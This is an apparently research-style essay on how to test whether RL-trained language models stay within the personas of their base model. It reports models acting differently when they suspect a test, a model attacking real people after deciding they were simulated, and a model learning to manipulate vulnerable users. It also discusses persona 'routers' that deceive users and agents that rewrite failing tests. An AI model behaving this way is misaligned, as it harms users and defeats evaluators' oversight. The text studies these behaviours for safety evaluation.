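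Removing names and formatting may not be enough to keep judges blind. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 27,803 records from 80 models and found stable patterns of behaviour attributable to the model, after allowing for the task and the surrounding software. A judge who has used a model a lot might recognise it from these patterns. Researchers can ask judges to guess the source after rating, then check whether the ratings vary with the guesses.

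### Whether a trained model can still play other roles

Role-play tests measure how much of the base model's set of personas is still available. They don't show whether the Assistant now falls outside that set, since a model can lose the ability to play a pirate without gaining any new character. The tests are still useful because damage to the mechanisms that keep characters distinct could produce an Assistant unlike any of them.

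Oh and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths problems in several ways, then gave the model maths problems while assigning it one of 16 roles, including experts, workers and a kindergartener. They also used PersonaGym, a separate role-play benchmark, to score how consistently it stayed in character. The last row of the table shows the model trained with a randomly chosen role attached to each problem and a reward that depended only on the answer.

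| Training | MATH-500 accuracy, worst role | MATH-500 accuracy, best role | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 3.19 |
| SFT | 30.3% | 37.2% | 2.53 |
| RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 3.06 |
| RLVR with random roles | 41.0% | 48.6% | 3.41 |

RLVR made the model's performance slightly more consistent across roles but made the model slightly worse at staying in character. Training it to imitate worked solutions harmed role-play much more. Reinforcement learning with random roles improved role-play even though the reward didn't measure it, so the decline under ordinary RLVR probably comes from practising in only one role. Performance didn't become more consistent in programming. On easy coding problems, the worst role's accuracy was 74% of the best role's before RLVR and 72% after.

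Steadier accuracy also doesn't clearly indicate better role-play. A convincing kindergartener should fail at competition maths, so a model that solves more problems in that role is playing it less faithfully, even if only its skill has changed.

The kindergartener comparison mentioned earlier is weaker evidence. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, preferred the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no RLVR, in 50.2% of pairs. It preferred those of Qwen3-32B, which had RLVR, in 33.0%, and the rest were ties. The two models also differ in size, developer and training data, so RLVR may not be the reason for the gap.

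A larger study of role-play, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned one version of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models on insecure code, and a second version of each on secure code. Each version then played 100 characters, answering 30 questions from a moral questionnaire ten times as each character. For example, a model playing a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants rated, from 0 to 5, how much it agreed that all children need to learn respect for authority.

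The insecure versions gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Across the four models, the KL divergence from the original distribution of ratings averaged 1.41 nats for the insecure versions and 0.40 for the secure ones. The original models differed from each other by 0.13 nats on average.

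The characters also became less consistent. The study defines robustness as one divided by the average spread of a character's repeated answers to the same question. Robustness fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and a 75% fall means the spread is four times as large. But it also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. A study of reinforcement learning would need a similar harmless control, such as training for the same number of steps on a task unrelated to character.

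General damage to the models doesn't explain the results well. Their scores on a broad knowledge test did not detectably drop, and the insecure GPT-4o gave the right number every time the researchers asked it to look up a value in a table.

If training on insecure code had only selected a malicious character, the fine-tuned model should answer the questionnaire as the original model does when it plays such a character. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played toxic characters. But most of the models fine-tuned on insecure code, answering without a role, gave high ratings to nearly everything, including care and fairness. So none of the toxic characters the researchers tried explains the change. A malicious character that lies on questionnaires might explain it, and ruling that out would require testing how the models act.

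### What judges can get wrong

Judges may respond to how a model describes its conduct and miss what it did. *Persona Vectors in Games* steered Qwen2.5-7B along a direction for forgiveness while it played games about trust. GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. After a betrayal, for example, it wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent its partner a cautious sum of about $30. In another game, steering towards altruism tripled the ratings but raised the money offered by only half. The Stanford project on sycophancy also found that a judge's scores and a persona vector's measurements moved in opposite directions. Judges of plausibility should therefore see the actions first, without the model's explanation.

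Language-model judges may also find conduct natural because their own training rewarded it, since most have gone through reinforcement learning. Human judges have a different bias, which is that people tend to attribute human traits to chatbots that write fluently, as Molinaro and colleagues note. Researchers can check both kinds of judge by mixing in records of known origin, such as real human conduct and the actions of a program built to pursue a strange goal. If the judges rate the strange program as plausible, their approval of the trained model is weak evidence that its conduct looks human.

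The most serious problem is that almost any act fits some character. A judge who sees an agent delete a colleague's files can imagine a saboteur, a perfectionist or someone who misread the instructions. These stories are easy to produce because the judge makes them up after seeing the act.

Predicting the model's choices is much harder. One panel could read half of a model's record and write a short description of its character's temperament and aims. A second panel, given only that description and some new situations, would pick which of several actions the model took in each. With four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers would run the same procedure on real people to learn how accurate it can be. If the second panel were right 60% of the time for people and 58% for the model, descriptions of character would predict the model's choices about as well as they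 predict a person's. If the model's figure were 30%, the descriptions would barely improve on guessing. A low score could still come from a model that switches between ordinary characters depending on the task, so the researchers would need to repeat the test within a single kind of task.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, in which case the judges would not be rating its usual behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published figures on this in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

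*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses evidence on whether models act on the suspicion that they are being tested. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own audits, which used interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness inside the model. In 43% of transcripts, a judge model connected this awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

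*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of Claude Fable 5.2's runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's share only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single environment. Still, a panel judging Fable 5.2 would see a considerably more honest character with the added line than without it.

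A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so leaving out the runs in which it mentions one does not solve the problem. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in UK AISI's testing but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so a model's activations can contain the distinction even if the model never mentions it.

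Bad conduct can also be informative when a model suspects that the situation isn't real. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. As in Betley's example, the model often convinced itself on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Judges might well find this conduct plausible, because a person who decides that the victims don't count is a familiar character.

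More realistic tests would help, and UK AISI has built a tool that simulates the settings in which people use models. Researchers can also run each situation with and without a line announcing a test, as peralice did, and have judges rate the two sets of records separately. The human comparison group should receive the same line, since people also behave differently when they know someone is watching.

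## A threshold that observations could violate

A measurement tests the persona constraint only if someone states beforehand which result would violate it. A threshold claim does this by specifying a quantity to measure, a reference model, a set of prompts, a limit and an amount of training. If any of these is left unspecified, supporters can explain away an unfavorable result, for example by arguing that the reference should have been an earlier checkpoint. Doubters can also dismiss a favorable result by asking for a longer run.

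Before their main experiments, Kou and colleagues wrote down six hypotheses about how reinforcement learning changes a model's use of the word "wait", along with results that would refute each one. Three hypotheses failed, one test was inconclusive, and they did not run the other two. One of the failed hypotheses was that "wait" and similar words would become a verbal habit with little connection to mistakes. To test it, they inserted an arithmetic error into some partial solutions and compared how often the model wrote such a word within two sentences with how often it did so after correct steps. The hypothesis would fail if d′, a standard measure of this difference, clearly rose by more than 0.25, and d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09.

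The choice of limit can decide the result. Kou and colleagues predicted that if a base model hardly used "wait", reinforcement learning alone would not raise the rate above 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens. All 18 runs stayed within this limit, and the highest ended at 0.29. But they also set a stricter rule, under which any run that reached 0.05 counted against the prediction, so the run that ended at 0.29 is a counterexample. They suggest that the habit was already latent in that run's base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's developers don't make clear whether its pretraining data included reasoning traces.

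Results also depend on the sampling temperature, because lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly. The final checkpoint of OLMo-3's RL-Zero run used "wait" 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1, but 76.5 times at 0.6. An earlier checkpoint had reached 17.0 at the higher temperature. If a claim doesn't name the temperature and the checkpoint, the researcher can choose among these numbers afterwards.

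The measurement can also be wrong. One language-model judge's labels showed the share of sentences in which the model revised its work falling from 26.0% to 12.9% during training, but experts who labelled the same 60 sentences found a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%. Kou and colleagues also checked an automatic detector of changed values and could confirm only 5 of 50 cases it had flagged, so they treated that test as inconclusive. A threshold claim needs a rule for inconclusive results, so that a faulty measurement doesn't count as evidence for or against it.

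### Explaining apparent exceptions

According to Marks and colleagues, behaviour extremely different from that of any real person, fictional character or other persona is evidence against the persona selection model. They add that it is often difficult to tell whether a given behaviour qualifies. They discuss several that seem to, and offer an explanation for each:

- Limited capability explains why models miscount the letters in "strawberry". The network doesn't know the answer, so it can't portray an Assistant who does.
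- Contradictory traits, namely skill at arithmetic and a habit of answering "No", explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed itself over 3 + 5 = 8.
- Leakage can explain the coin toss, since the Assistant's preferences may affect text written in other voices.
- Faults in the network explain why some strings of nonsense make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues compare this to getting a story's author drunk, which changes how the character behaves.
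- Sometimes the character breaks down altogether. A model asked to repeat the word "company" many times may eventually produce text that resembles its pretraining data.

Each explanation is plausible, but together they could account for almost any observation. An explanation is fair when it has consequences researchers can check beyond the exception it was brought in to explain.

If limited capability explains a mistake, the base model should make the same mistake when it plays a competent character, and the mistake shouldn't depend on who benefits from it. A model that gets a calculation wrong only when the error increases its reward is evidently able to do the calculation correctly.

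If contradictory traits explain Haiku's answer, removing one of them should remove the contradiction. The question "What is 3 + 5?" can't be answered with "No", so Haiku should answer it correctly without reversing itself.

Leakage should carry over only traits that the Assistant has. If a model also favoured coin tosses that led to outcomes the Assistant was indifferent to, that preference would have to come from somewhere else. Researchers can write checks like this into a threshold claim, with a rule that an exception counts in full unless its explanation passes the check.

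The word "refine" also needs a limit. In Marks and colleagues' forelimb comparison, a bat's wing does something its ancestor's forelimb could not. Long training could similarly change the Assistant gradually until it no longer resembled any character in the pretraining text, although it had developed from one. This would violate the persona constraint even if training had built no mechanism in the network from scratch.

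Marks and colleagues also expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment, and not from unpredictable alien drives. This prediction comes closer to a claim about goals than anything based on wording does, but it is still easy to satisfy, because "ambition" covers nearly any attempt to gain power. A stricter version would require the trait to predict what the model does next.

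### Five measurements and five policies

The following claims share a reference (the finished base model), a fixed set of new prompts and a fixed training run. The limits are illustrative.

| Measurement | Claim about the trained policy |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | KL(policy ‖ base) averages less than 14 nats per response |
| Likelihood under the best personas | The best mixture of 200 listed personas is within 14 nats per response of the policy |
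| Persona directions | Mixing the personas' average activations leaves no more of the change unexplained than it does for a harmless change of format |
| Legibility | Two readers working separately can follow at least 95% of the reasoning |
| Judged plausibility | Judges find at least 90% of responses plausible for a person with the same skill |

The first limit comes from the ceiling on selection, which is 13.8 nats for a persona with a weight of one in a million. The other limits have no such derivation, so researchers would have to set them using models whose status they already know.

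The next table applies these claims to five invented policies, one response at a time. The first four satisfy the persona constraint, because their aims belong to characters the base model can play. The fifth is a router whose goal belongs to none of its personas.

| Policy | KL divergence | Best personas | Persona directions | Legibility | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare persona, selected exactly | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
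| Sharpened default | Fail | Fail | Borderline | Pass | Pass |
| Persona with new tool syntax | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Private shorthand, ordinary aims | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Fail | Pass |
| Router | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The rare persona passes the KL test if its weight is above one in a million, and it passes the mixture test if the list includes a persona close to it. The sharpened policy fails both tests on long responses, because small differences in consistency add up. Its activations may also fall slightly outside the range of the personas' averages, because it always does what the personas usually do.

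Only the router breaks the constraint, yet it is one of only two policies that pass every test. Three of the four harmless policies fail at least two. Researchers can correct some of these false alarms by leaving tool syntax out of the score, translating shorthand before scoring it, and adding versions of each persona sampled at lower temperatures, so that a sharpened policy doesn't fail just for being more consistent. None of these corrections helps to detect the router.

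### Why a router passes

Marks and colleagues illustrate the problem with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob only up to 2020. Developers train a model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone asks about the Olympics. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know what happened, but the system still deceives the user.

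Every response from this router is one that Alice or Bob would give, so examining responses one at a time will find nothing wrong, however good the measurement is. The deception is in which character answers which question, so a test has to compare responses to different prompts.

The persona selection model suggests how to do this. It treats training as evidence about who the Assistant is, and this kind of evidence multiplies the odds between two characters by the same factor in every context. Suppose the base model answers as Alice nine times as often as Bob on every subject. After training, it answers as Alice 99% of the time on ordinary questions and 1% of the time on questions about the Olympics. No single factor can produce both changes, because training has multiplied the odds of Alice over Bob by 11 on ordinary questions and divided them by 891 on Olympic ones.

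KL divergence from the base model barely detects this. If we count only which character answers, the divergence is 0.07 nats on ordinary questions and 2.2 nats on Olympic ones. Fitting one set of mixture weights to all the questions detects it better, but only if the researcher reports results for each subject separately. If 1% of the questions concern the Olympics, the best single mixture is 3.8 nats from the policy on those questions but only 0.04 nats away on average across all questions.

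A lying Alice would give the same first answers as the router. A follow-up question about an event in 2023 could distinguish them, because Alice would still know the answer and Bob would not. The router could switch back to Alice, but then the speaker would change mid-conversation, and using a single set of weights for the whole text makes that change detectable.

Reinforcement learning has already produced behaviour with this structure. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users in a therapy setting. Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated into giving good feedback for harmful answers, the model learned to recognise them from their earlier messages. It behaved harmfully towards them and normally towards everyone else. A random sample of 50 conversations would include only one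 such user on average. This may not be a true router, though, because a manipulative therapist who picks out vulnerable clients is a possible character.

Zhang and colleagues' role-play method gives a benign example. They tested 165 fixed persona conditions on the same 672 questions, some calling for a readiness to intervene and others for a complementary behaviour. Personas that did better on one kind of question generally did worse on the other. A model trained to choose its persona to suit the task succeeded on 75.3% of the first kind and 82.1% of the second, a combination no fixed prompt reached. But a good professional also knows when to intervene, so a policy that matches no fixed persona doesn't thereby show an inhuman goal, and the researcher still has to find out what the switching achieves.

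Marks and colleagues expect a router to be simple compared with the personas it controls and to have a goal that developers could easily predict from the training. The training reward is therefore the best place to start looking for one. If the policy switches personas exactly where switching increases reward, and no description of a single character predicts those switches, the router explanation becomes much more plausible.

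### A worked protocol

OLMo-3 is well suited to a test because its developers released every training stage, checkpoint and data point, as *Olmo 3* (2025) describes. The release includes a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* points out that, for most models, it is unclear whether a new behaviour was absent from the base model, merely improbable or already in the pretraining data.

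The protocol below is a proposal, and all its numbers are illustrative.

1. The researcher publishes the claim: "At the end of the released RL-Zero maths run, one mixture of the finished base model's listed personas will be within a set limit of the policy on new prompts, sampled at a temperature of 1." The limit comes from the controls in steps 5 and 6, before anyone scores the policy.
2. The researcher lists 200 personas, each with a short profile taken from an existing document, and includes each one at three temperatures.
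3. The researcher writes 1,000 prompts in five groups, such as maths, coding, personal advice, negotiation and tasks with an opportunity to cheat, then randomly assigns half of each group to fitting and half to scoring.
4. The policy answers every prompt. The researcher fits the persona weights v to the answers in the fitting half and uses them to score the other half.
5. The researcher trains 20 inside controls, which are copies of the base model that have learned a persona it could already play.
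6. The researcher trains outside controls, including a policy rewarded for following an arbitrary code and a router built on purpose.

The score in step 4 is the average, over the scoring half, of

ln policy(y | x) − ln Σ v(d) × p(y | x, d)

where x is the prompt, y the policy's answer and d a persona's profile. Fitting the weights to one half and scoring the other slightly overestimates the distance on average, because the weights aren't quite the best ones for the new answers. Fitting and scoring on the same answers slightly underestimates it. Reporting both shows how much the fitting matters.

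*Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) turns this kind of split into a formal test that works for mixtures at any sample size. The researcher uses one half of the data to choose a rival to the hypothesis. On the other half, the researcher divides the rival's likelihood by the highest likelihood the hypothesis can achieve. If the hypothesis is true, this ratio exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time. That is because it is no larger than the ratio of the fixed rival's likelihood to the true one, which averages at most 1, and a nonnegative quantity with an average of at most 1 can't exceed 20 more than 5% of the time. With OLMo-3, the policy's own probabilities can serve as the rival. For a model whose probabilities are secret, the researcher could fine-tune another model on half of its answers and use that as the rival.

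*Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) stresses that the guarantee depends on the hypothesis being correctly specified. No list of 200 personas is complete, and the base model doesn't infer the speaker perfectly. An error of 0.01 nats per response adds up to 5 nats over 500 responses, which exceeds the 3 nats (a ratio of 20) needed to reject the hypothesis. The formal test would therefore eventually reject almost any policy, so the controls are needed to show how large a distance matters.

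To make an inside control, the researcher gives the base model a character profile, has it answer prompts as that character, and trains a copy of the model on the answers without the profile. The researcher should train some copies with reinforcement learning instead, using a reward equal to the log of an answer's probability under the character minus the log of its probability under the copy. This reward is highest on average when the copy matches the character exactly. Half of the characters should be missing from the list of 200, to show how much distance an incomplete list creates. The answers should be about as long as the policy's, because small errors accumulate with every token.

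For the arbitrary code, the reward could depend on the number of words in the request. In the failing-test example, the policy would repair the program if the number was even and rewrite the test if it was odd, a rule that no temperament explains. The two engineers repair a program at most 80% of the time and rewrite a test 5% of the time, so this policy is at least 1.6 nats per task from any fixed mixture of them, and the total passes 14 nats on the ninth task.

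*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design, training OLMo 3 and other models to produce a chosen string after fine-tuning has made it more or less likely. Researchers could use this method to make outside controls that start at different distances from the base model. They would need to check that the behaviour is still there at the end. When Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait" 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens and then trained it with reinforcement learning on maths, the word disappeared completely.

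Suppose the controls gave these distances, in nats per response:

| Model | One set of weights for all prompts | Separate weights for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of the 20 inside controls | 14 | 11 |
| Policy following an arbitrary code | 62 | 60 |
| Router built on purpose | 35 | 9 |

The researcher sets the limit for a single set of weights at 14 nats. If the real policy is inside the persona set and its errors resemble those of the 20 controls, the chance that its result exceeds all of theirs is one in 21, or just under 5%. A result of 12 nats would satisfy the claim. A result of 33 nats that fell to 10 with separate weights would suggest that the policy routes between personas. A result of 58 nats that fell only to 55 would suggest behavior that none of the listed personas produces.

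Fitting separate weights for each group of prompts reveals a router only if the router switches personas between those groups. A router that responds to a user's vulnerability could behave the same way in all five groups, so separate weights could miss it. To look for such a trigger, the researcher could sort the prompts used for fitting by which persona best explains each answer, look for what the prompts in each set have in common, and test the suspected trigger on the half reserved for scoring.

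In a more expensive experiment, the researcher could train two base models, one with and one without documents about a particular character, and then give both the same reward for an aim that only this character has. If both models acquired the aim equally quickly, the documents would have made no difference, which would be evidence against the persona constraint.

The "chicken" experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that such edits are feasible. Editing 10 billion tokens of mid-training data raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy from 2.4% to 37.2% when its response began with an opening that ends in "Chicken". But the experiment also shows that removing an association is difficult. After the edit, the model almost never chose to open with "Okay", but that opening still improved its reasoning when the researchers supplied it, probably because the association existed before mid-training.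 Documents about the missing character would therefore also have to be absent from all earlier training.

### Wording and goals

Even a policy that clearly exceeds the limit may only be writing strangely. The persona constraint covers goals, while likelihood is calculated from text.

The word "wait" in OLMo-3 illustrates the difference, because its wording became less normal while it kept its function. During reinforcement learning, the share of uses written in the standard form "Wait," fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, and sentences that began with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. But in the same test with inserted errors, the word became a better sign that something was wrong.

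Ordinary wording can also hide an aim. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a model receives a hidden instruction, for example to love owls and to pass that love on through all its responses. A second model fine-tuned on those responses can pick up the trait even if the text seems unrelated to owls. The paper examines how much of a trained model's behaviour the base model can explain, and as its title indicates, the base model can detect intentions that prompted classifiers miss. If this holds for aims learned through reward, a base model could be a better detector than a judge who only reads the text.

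To test which goal an agent has, researchers need situations in which different goals lead to different choices. A coding agent whose goal is a working program and one whose goal is only to pass the tests will usually do the same thing. They differ if a test is wrong or if an untested part of the program is broken. An agent whose goal is the user's approval may act differently from both when the user will never see the result. Researchers vary the available means and look for the outcome the agent keeps pursuing.

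The two-panel prediction test described earlier can turn this into a threshold claim, for example that the second panel's accuracy is no more than 10 percentage points below that for the inside controls. Private shorthand doesn't affect the result if the panels see only actions. A router should fail this test when the situations cover several contexts, because a description of either Alice or Bob would predict the wrong answers to some questions.

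### What each side could accept as a loss

Defenders of the persona constraint could agree to concede if a policy exceeded the limit in two separate training runs and also pursued an outcome that no short character description predicted. The policy would have to pursue that outcome competently, to rule out limited capability as an explanation, and across several formats, to rule out new syntax. Defenders could have a fixed period to find a description that makes the base model behave the same way on new prompts, and would concede if they found none.

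Doubters could concede if the policy stayed below the limit in every group of prompts, its choices were as predictable as those of the inside controls, and the same tests detected nearly all the outside controls. Without this last condition, the policy might pass only because the tests were too weak.

Such a result would not count against every doubter's view. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the persona selection model roughly works for now and expects it to fail when training produces a superintelligence. To make a claim that present models could refute, someone with this view would have to predict a trend. They might predict that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the distance from the persona set by at least 5 nats more than it does for inside controls given the same number of updates. A flat trend over a hundredfold increase would then count against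 their view. Someone who replies that motives mostly persist through later training would predict the opposite.

Marks and colleagues consider it plausible that their theory will remain as useful as it is now, and also plausible that it will become much less useful. That position is reasonable given the evidence, but neither outcome would contradict it, so someone else has to defend the stricter constraint.

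Refuting a single claim also would not refute the general theory. In *Evolutionary Psychology is Falsifiable*, Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026) answer a similar complaint about their own field. They argue that it produces specific hypotheses that tests can refute, and they give examples of some that failed. This defence works only if failed hypotheses also reduce confidence in the framework behind them. Supporters of the persona selection model could say in advance how many failed threshold claims would make them stop using it to predict the behaviour of heavily trained models.

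Of the five measurements, likelihood under the best mixture of personas comes closest to meeting the requirements for a test. It compares the policy with the base model's characters, its ideal value for pure selection is zero, and using a single set of weights can reveal some routers. But there is no complete list of personas to include in the mixture, and the measurement can't distinguish a strange goal from a strange style. The choice test covers goals but has no comparable zero point, so the best available claim would require a policy to pass both tests.

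### Access and gaming

Outsiders can't run this protocol on most of the strongest models, because it requires the base model's probabilities. Even developers who release a trained model may keep its base model private. *Olmo 3* notes that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model. Substituting another company's base model would add the differences between the two base models to the measured distance.

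Companies could run the test themselves, as Anthropic did when it tried the coin toss on the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To make the result more credible, outsiders could write the prompts and persona profiles and keep them secret until the company had finalized the policy. The company could then return the two models' probabilities for the text without releasing either model.

Developers can also undermine a measurement by training on it. In *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, Carneiro found that a judge's deference score and a persona vector's projection disagreed about the same responses, and that the simplest way of combining the two in the reward did not remove the disagreement. If likelihood under a friendly persona were part of the reward, a policy could learn to sound like that persona while making different choices. Similarly, if training includes a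 KL penalty, a small KL divergence may show only that the penalty worked, not that reinforcement learning tends to stay near existing personas.

Choosing among checkpoints has the same effect, though weaker. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, measures all of them and releases the one closest to the persona set. The released version will look closer than it is, because the developer has also selected for favourable measurement errors. Measuring it again on new prompts would remove much of this advantage. The developer would also need to report the other 19 results, because the persona constraint is a claim about what reinforcement learning does, not only about the released version.
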